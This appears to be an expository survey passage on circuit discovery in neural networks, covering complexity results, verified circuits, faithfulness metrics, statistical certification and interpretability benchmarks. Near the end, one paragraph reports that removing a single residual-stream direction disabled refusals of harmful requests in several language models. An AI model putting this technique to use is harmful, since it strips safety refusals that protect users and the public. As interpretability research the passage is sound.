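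Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. There are astronomically many routes between two distant cities, yet a satnav finds the shortest one almost immediately because it can rule out most routes without examining them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that, for many versions of circuit discovery, no such shortcut works on every network, given a standard assumption in computer science.

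### What "hard" means

A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every subset of *n* components takes 2ⁿ steps, a number that doubles with each extra component. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many scheduling and packing puzzles. People have looked for such methods for decades, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists.

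Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one particular quantity is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) gives the example of vertex cover, where we have points joined by lines and want *k* points that together touch every line. We can take any untouched line and try each of its two ends, since one of them must be in the answer. After *k* choices there are at most 2ᵏ cases, or 1,024 if *k* is 10, however many points there are. This makes vertex cover fixed-parameter tractable.

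In the clique problem, we look for *k* points that are all joined to one another. Nobody knows a similar trick for this. Among 1,000 points, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of 10 to check, and the number rises steeply as we add points. Computer scientists believe that clique is fixed-parameter intractable, meaning that the search stays hard even when *k* is small.

When finding the best answer would take too long, we might accept one that is guaranteed to be close. A problem is inapproximable if no fast method can guarantee a close answer. Whether a problem is inapproximable therefore depends on how we define "close", for example as a circuit with at most five more components than the smallest, or one at most 1% larger.

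### Turning a puzzle into a network

Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of layered neurons without attention. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network after the other neurons are removed. The basic problem is to find, for one input, a sufficient circuit no larger than a given limit.

They proved that this is NP-hard by translating clique into it. Suppose we want to know whether any three people in a group all know one another, and at least three pairs of people do. We can build a network with four layers:

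1. One input neuron, which outputs 1.
2. One neuron for each person, which copies that 1.
3. One neuron for each pair who know each other. It adds the values of the two people's neurons and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only if both of those neurons are present.
4. One output neuron, which outputs 1 if at least three pair neurons are on.

Now we look for a sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons. If three people all know one another, their three neurons, the three pair neurons, the input and the output form such a circuit. Conversely, any sufficient circuit needs the input, the output and at least three working pair neurons, which leaves room for at most three people's neurons. Three people form only three pairs, so they must all know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve clique quickly.

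For *k* people the limit is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons, which doesn't depend on the size of the group. The network always has one input, one output and four layers. So the problem stays hard even if we look only for small circuits in shallow networks. Allowing the circuit's output to be slightly wrong doesn't help here, because the output is always 0 or 1.

### Which searches are hard

The results for a single input are mixed:

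| What the search looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-hard, fixed-parameter intractable and inapproximable |
| A small set of neurons to ablate or patch that changes the output as intended | NP-hard |
| A small necessary set, which shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size from which no neuron or group of neurons can be removed | Open |
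| A quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one neuron it can't lose | Fast |
| Neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Fast |

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is also NP-hard. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. A single run is enough to check it on one input, but a network with 100 yes-or-no input variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

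A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit. We put the components in any order and remove the first half. If the output stays the same, we remove more, and if it changes, we put some back. We keep halving the search range until we find, for example, that removing the first 500 components leaves the output the same but removing the 501st as well changes it. With 32,000 components, this takes about 15 runs. But it shows only that the 501st component matters once the first 500 are gone, and most of the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary.

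### What the theorems imply for real networks

The network in the proof was constructed to encode a known hard problem, not trained. NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works on every network, but training might produce networks with structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorems don't establish how often a trained network is a hard case.

A model's structure can make the search much easier. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied the related problem of finding which inputs a fixed classifier can do without. Checking whether even one input can be removed is intractable in general. But for a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, the check was feasible over all 4.3 billion combinations of block values. Each leaf gives the same prediction for a range of inputs, so it was enough to compare leaves. Eleven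 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test images, but preserving every prediction over all combinations required 15. Similarly, a circuit that passes on sampled prompts could fail on others.

ACDC and the gradient shortcuts can still be useful despite these theorems. Because they are fast, they can't always find the smallest circuit if the standard assumption is right, but this usually matters little, since a circuit with 80 edges is nearly as useful as one with 68. The results on approximation rule out a fast method that gets within whatever percentage of the smallest size we choose, but a fast method that guarantees a circuit at most twice the smallest size might still be possible.

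When a search fails to find a small circuit, researchers can't conclude that none exists. If ACDC returns 5,000 edges for some behaviour, the network may use all 5,000, or ACDC may have missed a circuit of 50. The theorems give no reason to expect a fast test that could always distinguish these cases.

Applying results about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) to transformers also requires extrapolation. Transformers contain MLP layers and are generally more complicated, so the search is unlikely to be easier in the worst case. But most circuit searches in language models use whole attention heads and layers as nodes, which are far fewer than neurons.

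### Circuits with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) accept slow searches to get guarantees. Ordinary methods check a circuit on a sample of inputs, while their method proves that the circuit's output stays close to the network's on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel.

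The proofs come from neural network verification, a field that developed around proving that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. A verifier tracks the range of values each neuron could take. For example, if *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes ReLU(2*x* − 1) must output something between 0 and 0.2. Carrying these ranges through the network gives limits on the final output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each.

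Verifiers normally examine one network, but checking a circuit requires comparing it with the full network. Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network that feeds the same image to both, which they call a siamese encoding. The verifier then tries to prove that the two scores for the right answer never differ by more than a tolerance *δ*. The search works like ACDC, but it removes whole components and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds.

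This guarantee covers changes to the input while the components outside the circuit stay at zero. A second guarantee covers patching, where the circuit runs on the original image and the components outside it take the values they would have on some other image in the region. The verifier has to show that the answer stays close whichever image supplies those values.

They tested the method on four small vision networks. In three of them the components are filters, pattern detectors that a network slides across an image. For the input guarantee, the results were:

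| Task | Components | Time, ordinary search | Time, verified search | Average circuit size, ordinary and verified | Ordinary circuits that held across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% |
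| Small photos of objects and animals | 72 filters | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% |

The verified circuits all hold by construction. Most ordinary circuits failed even though they were only slightly smaller, so a few extra components were often enough to make a circuit hold. However, each circuit is verified only for three images and their near-copies. In the classification tasks, the three images came from the same class, but a proof about them doesn't explain how the network recognises that class in general.

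Proofs about patching took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation passed this check between 33% and 63% of the time. On the photo network, the verified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they were only slightly simpler than the full network.

### How small is minimal?

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a toy network with two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1. Component A equals *q*; B and C equal *p*; D and E are 1 when *p* and *q* differ and 0 otherwise; and F is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the output is always *q*.

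| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | The same, and no faithful circuit is smaller | A |

Removing components one at a time can get stuck with components A, B and C if B and C can only be removed together. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed guarantees only local minimality. With 32,000 edges, that could take about 512 million tests in the worst case.

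The one-at-a-time search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Monotonicity fails in the toy network, where A is faithful but A and B together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, monotonicity holds if a circuit must pass both the input and patching checks. One condition is that any mixture of internal values from two inputs must also arise from some single input. This is a demanding condition, and it fails even in the three-unit network from the debate over dormant pathways, where the first and third units always match on ordinary inputs.

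When the rule holds, one way to look for the smallest circuit is to collect "blocking sets", which are sets of components whose joint removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if removing A breaks the network, and removing B and C together also breaks it, every faithful circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, so it must have at least two components. The method then finds the smallest group of components that includes at least one member of each collected set. If that group is faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit. If not, its size is still a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit.

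Finding this group is another NP-hard problem, known as minimum hitting set, but existing software often solves it quickly. On the digit network, the one-at-a-time search sometimes found circuits as small as the lower limit. This is some evidence that real cases can be easier than the worst case, but that network has only 31 components. Checking every set of up to three of them takes at most 4,991 tests, whereas a network with 32,000 edges has about 5.5 trillion sets of three edges.

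### How far this is from language models

On the photo network, the verified search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, testing 32,000 edges one by one would take about 15 days for a single circuit. It would actually take much longer, because verification is itself NP-hard and each test would involve a far larger network. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say transformers remain a major challenge.

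Text also needs a different kind of region from images, because a slightly altered token vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, while a slightly altered photo is still a photo. A useful proof about indirect object identification would have to cover other names and sentences, which are separate points rather than a small neighbourhood around one prompt.

Hadad and colleagues suggest future work on probabilistic and statistical guarantees, which seem more realistic for language models. If a circuit passes on all 300 randomly chosen prompts not used in the search, we can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 99% of prompts from the same source. The test takes only 300 runs each of the circuit and the network, whatever their size, but it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

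## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually require a circuit to be faithful, meaning that it should reproduce the network's behaviour when they ablate everything else.

A high faithfulness score can mislead in three ways. The researchers may have tested too few prompts and got a high score by chance. The score may be precise but a poor measure of whether the circuit gives the same answers as the network. Or the circuit may give the same answers through a different mechanism. Testing more prompts makes the first problem less likely but doesn't address the other two.

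The mechanism is the hardest of these to check. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two published explanations of one model that both looked valid but contradict each other. They argue that researchers should prefer explanations that not only fit the data but are also simple and predict results that weren't used to construct them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

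Wang and colleagues judged their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by three criteria. *M* is the full network, *C* is the circuit, and *F*(*X*) is the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the set *X*. *M* ∖ *K* is the network without the components in *K*.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) |
| Completeness | *F*(*C* ∖ *K*) is close to *F*(*M* ∖ *K*) for every set *K* of components in the circuit |
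| Minimality | For each component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes *F* a lot |

Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, one through components A and B and the other through D and E. Either route is enough on its own. A fifth component, G, does nothing. *F* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
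|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B, D, E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, D, E, G | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, D | No | No | No |

The circuit with only A and B matches the network until we remove A and B from both. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the network still scores 1 using the route through D and E. The minimality test removes other components first because, in the circuit with both routes, removing A alone changes nothing, and a simpler test would call A unnecessary. If D and E are removed first, removing A destroys the behaviour, which shows that A is needed when the other route is absent.

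The IOI circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the network's 3.56, a faithfulness score of 87%. Completeness was harder to establish, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets to test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the logit differences of the circuit and the network stayed close. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found a gap as large as 3.09, nearly as large as the network's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't explain them.

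A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score, differed from the full network by only 0.1. It was therefore more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but clearly less complete when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. If the team had selected circuits by faithfulness alone, they would have chosen the simpler one, even though it leaves out heads the network can use.

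### Two common scores

The most common faithfulness score for tasks like IOI is the recovered logit difference:

100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the network).

The main alternative to logit difference is KL divergence, which compares the network's and the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The two metrics can give very different results. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 60%, "John" 10% and all other tokens 30%, while the circuit gives them 6%, 1% and 93%. "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But the KL divergence is about 1.3, which is large, because the circuit gives both names much lower probabilities than the network does.

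Both scores are valid. The logit difference measures how the network chooses between two names, while KL divergence also covers how it predicts that a name should come next. KL divergence therefore penalises a circuit for leaving out anything that affects the output, including parts that have little to do with choosing the name.

### Causal scrubbing

These scores depend on which components are in the circuit, not on what researchers say the components do, so a circuit with every head mislabelled would get the same score as one with correct labels. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a stricter test that also checks the labels.

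A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. We can test this by replacing their output on the Mary and John sentence with their output on "When Anna and Peter went to the park, Peter gave a book to", where the repeated name is in the same place. If the hypothesis is right, the network will still answer "Mary".

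Causal scrubbing makes every such replacement at once:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph, and state which part of the network computes each variable.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters, choose a random prompt on which its variable has the same value, and use that prompt to compute the part's output.
3. Do the same for the inputs to that part, with newly chosen prompts.
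4. Give everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant a value from an unrelated prompt.
5. Compare the network's average prediction error with its normal error.

The usual summary is the percentage of performance preserved. It is 100% if the error doesn't change, and 0% if the error rises to the level produced by randomly shuffling the network's outputs between prompts.

In the IOI example, the model should lose some performance, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads also pass on the repeated name, although the name has a smaller effect than its position. Ordinary ablation would not reveal the omission, because it lets the heads in the circuit compute their own outputs.

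The main drawback is that the full test takes a lot of computation, because each route through the network needs its own prompts and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider this often intractable. Vague hypotheses also pass too easily. A hypothesis that every detail of the prompt matters everywhere allows no replacements, so it scores 100% without explaining anything.

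### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate at every word or only at some
- whether to corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

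They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The IOI circuit's score depends heavily on these choices. Wang and colleagues' method gave a score of 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the network does, and a score below 0% means it favours the wrong name. Scores were higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, and lower when they patched in values from single prompts instead of averages. The method that best matched the original claim, that particular edges are active at particular words, gave a median score well above 100%.

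The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Calculating percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on IOI.

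The average also hides large differences between prompts. The middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others can therefore look accurate on average. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well.

The choice of ablation partly determines the circuit's task. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. If they are set to zero instead, that information is lost and the circuit must supply it too.

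The same point explains ACDC's poor results with patching on the two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms. In one of them, an important edge carries only the position of each word, which is the same on every prompt. Patching replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zeroing the edge destroys the information and makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had searched with patching but compared the results with the circuit needed when edges are zeroed. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit needed under patching instead, ACDC and the two other methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

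### When the worse circuit scores higher

People often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the circuit chosen this way is the one that better reproduces the network's answers.

The experiment used four search methods, run 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and acronyms. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. Each circuit's score was its KL divergence on 100 prompts, and its behaviour was measured on 100 others as the share of answers that matched the network's. For Greater-Than, the behaviour measure counted valid years instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better KL score has the worse behaviour.

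The behaviour test always used patching, while the KL score used patching, averages or zeros:

| Search method | Pairs misranked, patching | Pairs misranked, averages | Pairs misranked, zeros | Average behaviour lost in misranked pairs, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
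| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The patching figures are the fairest, because the score and the behaviour test use the same kind of intervention. The losses in these pairs are small, and some may be noise. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a difference of one percentage point is only about three of 300 answers. Some disagreement is also natural, because KL divergence depends on all the probabilities, while the behaviour test uses only the final answer.

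The losses with zeros were sometimes much larger. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones, which rules out the search method as a cause. On Greater-Than, scoring these circuits with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than choosing at random, and the average loss in those pairs was 25.5 percentage points. Patching misranked only 4.4%. Miller and colleagues found that zeros and patching test a circuit on different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. Replacing KL divergence with logit or probability differences misranked the search methods' circuits about as often.

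Geng and colleagues attribute misleading scores to what they call context distortion. A component in the circuit normally receives inputs from the whole network. The test replaces many of those inputs, so the component may compute something it never would in normal use. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement inputs.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the four tasks and ten others, all with a behaviour gap of at least 0.5 points, and restored the network's normal values on some connections outside both circuits. For 96 pairs, some choice of connections made the better circuit score higher, on new prompts as well as on those used in the search. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that context distortion can cause misranking, but it doesn't show how often distortion is the main cause, because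 the team tried up to 50 choices per pair and many pairs were close to begin with.

"Better" in this study means better behaviour. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without using its mechanism.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use statistical tests to make this comparison, along with three stricter tests of what an ideal circuit would do:

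- Equivalence: the circuit and the network should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows a range from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full network does.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

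They applied the strict tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into small networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures are the most useful because they show which edges can be removed. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and 20% of the edges of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

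The equivalence test is less convincing because it counts how often the circuit does worse but ignores by how much. A circuit that was always worse by a tiny amount would fail. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they detect no problem, which could also happen because there was too little data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

The published IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. Removing them also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But damage turned out to be a poor measure of quality. With patching, removing the whole network did less damage than removing just the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same effect when they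 ablated all the heads of GPT-2 small.

### How precisely the score is known

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses the role of luck. The method first requires researchers to state which prompts, interventions and score the claim is about. The score must lie between 0 and 1. A standard result then gives the margin of error after *n* independent tests:

√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*),

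where *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, *n* is 738.

This formula is valid only if researchers choose *n* in advance. In practice, they often look at the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee therefore uses anytime-valid intervals, which remain valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop.

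One way to construct these intervals is to imagine betting against the claim that the true average is *m*. We start with 1 unit of money and, after each test with score *Y*, multiply it by

1 + *λ*(*Y* − *m*),

where *λ* is a stake chosen from earlier results. If the true average is *m*, the bets are fair, and the chance that our money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, we rule out *m*. The values we haven't ruled out form the interval. This method is efficient when scores vary little, because a wrong *m* then loses quickly.

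Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits with between 3 and 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Each test copies a circuit's normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt and measures how much of the normal logit difference returns. For the 13-head circuit, the method needed 102 tests to establish that average recovery was at least 90%, while a simpler anytime-valid method needed 1,875.

The three-head circuit also passed, after 110 tests, with an estimated recovery of 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for 13 heads. Measuring recovery precisely therefore does little to show which heads belong in the circuit. Restoring normal values is a fairly lenient test, because components outside the circuit can respond to the restored signal and help produce the answer. Asiaee also caps each score at 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

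The choice of interventions can change a faithfulness score by more than its margin of error. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a handwritten-digit recognition network by swapping some of their internal values between two images. The best version agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are precise, but they measure agreement under different interventions. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates a chosen score but can't show that the explanation captures the network's real causal structure.

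### The minimum cost of a claim

Before testing a claim, researchers can also work out how much evidence it needs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that the minimum depends on what they call information distance. This measures how easily an experiment can distinguish the real network from the most similar network for which the claim would be false.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of heads between two prompts switches the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The most similar network that would make the claim false has a rate of exactly 90%. For a true rate *p* and a threshold *τ*, the information distance is

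*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*τ*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *τ*)),

which is about 0.0102 here. This is the KL divergence between the possible results of one test in the two networks. When several kinds of experiment are available, *D* is the value for the best mixture of them.

If *α* is the accepted chance of asserting a false claim, any method that is sure to confirm the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

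ln(1/*α*) / *D*

interventions. With *α* = 5%, the example needs at least 293. The cost rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. The next table compares the minimum with what He and colleagues needed in a small recurrent network, where they had to search among 42 sets of up to three units:

| True rate above the 90% threshold by | Theoretical minimum | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
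| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. If *D* is zero, no number of tests is enough. He and colleagues built two networks, one with loops and one without, that gave identical outputs to every input at a chosen delay. The networks differ in integrated information, a measure used in one theory of consciousness, but no experiment limited to those inputs and outputs could reveal the difference. Recording one internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

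### Certifying the size of a circuit

He and colleagues define circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose outputs must be swapped at the last word to change the answer in more than a chosen fraction of cases. Researchers can show that at most three heads are needed by finding one set of three that works, but they have to rule out every pair to show that two aren't enough.

Testing many sets and reporting the best is unreliable. With 100 prompts per set, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still accepted 16%. He and colleagues instead average the evidence over all the sets. With 470 candidates, the evidence for one must be about 470 times stronger than if it were the only candidate. Since evidence multiplies with each test, this takes only about three times as many tests. Their method accepted none of the false claims in 3,600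 trials.

They then audited seven instruction-tuned language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters, on IOI, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before the main tests, they used a search to propose sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate how well these sets worked. They also recorded each claim and predicted a range for the number of interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of these claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

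The success rate is high partly because the team chose claims that the pilot suggested were true, so it is weak evidence of how often published circuit claims are correct. The predictions of the resources needed are more impressive, because researchers can use them to plan an audit before running it.

Ruling out smaller sets took many more interventions, about 1,000 for all the one-head sets in a model and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. The team established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For example, three Qwen2.5 models recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads while the smaller and larger models each needed three.

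An explanation's size can differ even between models that differ only in their training seed. Five models with the design of GPT-2 small were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on IOI. The best pair of heads worked between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model. All five models needed two heads at a threshold of 90%, but two of them needed three at 95%, so part of the difference in size comes from the choice of threshold. One model went from needing two heads to needing three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%.

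These circuits are much smaller than the 26-head IOI circuit because they show only where researchers can switch the answer, which is one part of the mechanism. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the smallest set at the 90% threshold has three heads, all among the four S-Inhibition Heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Swapping the outputs of these three heads is enough to redirect the answer. The certificate does not cover how the network detects the repeated name or how the Name Movers copy the other name.

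He and colleagues also audited refusals in five of the models. With 120 to 200 tests per model, they certified that removing one direction from the residual stream stopped refusals on more than 90% of harmful requests. On a larger set of 572 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 65–91%, depending on the model, to at most 1.4%. The team counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase, so the certificate does not cover whether the model goes on to give harmful help.

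## Networks whose algorithm is known, and shared benchmarks

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still describe a mechanism the network doesn't use. To find out how often a search method returns such a circuit, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. No ordinary language model qualifies, since even circuits traced by hand may be wrong. Researchers have built small networks with known algorithms for this purpose, and have also agreed on shared tests for ordinary models.

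### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. This is the reverse of the decompiling method that recovers RASP-like programs from trained networks. Tracr works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each operation.
2. List the values each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
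3. Translate each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Operations at a single position become MLP blocks, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Convert the result into ordinary weight matrices.

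One of the tasks used to test the HyVE agent is a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The network that implements it has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one holds the MLP layer's "x" signal, and one holds the attention head's average of that signal. Anyone who runs a circuit search on this network can check the result against the program.

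Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, no two variables share a dimension, and there is no LayerNorm. A search method could do well on them just because the unused parts do nothing.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The compiled network used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this limited training changed how the network did the task, so the program no longer described the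 network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train new transformers to follow a known circuit. They decide in advance which component should compute each variable, and include extra attention heads that should play no part. Training then combines three goals:

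- When a variable is swapped between two inputs in the algorithm, swapping the matching component in the network should give the same answer.
- Swapping a component that matches no variable should leave the network's answer unchanged.
- Without any swaps, the network should give the right answer.

The second goal, which had no equivalent in an earlier method, penalises any effect on the output from components outside the supposed circuit. Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2 and a network adds up three components: A outputs 3*x* + 2, B outputs *x*, and C outputs −*x*. The supposed circuit contains only A. If *x* is 1, the network outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing A's value with its value from an input where *x* is 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the algorithm's output for that input. But replacing only B's value in the same way gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output even though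 it is outside the circuit.

InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 follow circuits compiled by Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The 84 small transformers on which Khan and colleagues tested agents come from this collection. The main 16 networks passed every swap in the validation data. Their weights are distributed much like those of naturally trained networks, and the circuits ACDC finds in them behave more like those it finds in natural networks than the circuits it finds in compiled networks do.

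However, whether the known circuit is the correct answer depends on the type of ablation. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with averages, but other components also mattered when they used zeros. This can happen because training lets the extra components contribute a constant amount, which remains when activations are swapped or averaged but is removed when they are set to zero.

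Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 networks and scored how well each separated the circuit's edges from the others. ACDC did best overall, although EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Subnetwork probing with masks on edges was a close third, and plain EAP did poorly. Subnetwork probing with masks on whole components did clearly worse than ACDC, although the two had performed about equally in earlier tests, which were mostly on hand-traced circuits.

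Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks won't work on large language models. EAP's result gives some reason to doubt this. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained until they passed every swap, and EAP relies on a single gradient. EAP may therefore have failed mainly because of how researchers made these networks, in which case its failure is weak evidence about how it would do on a language model. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence, because each network is tiny and does only one task.

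### A shared benchmark for ordinary models

In 2025, researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. Some of them then ran a competition on it, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

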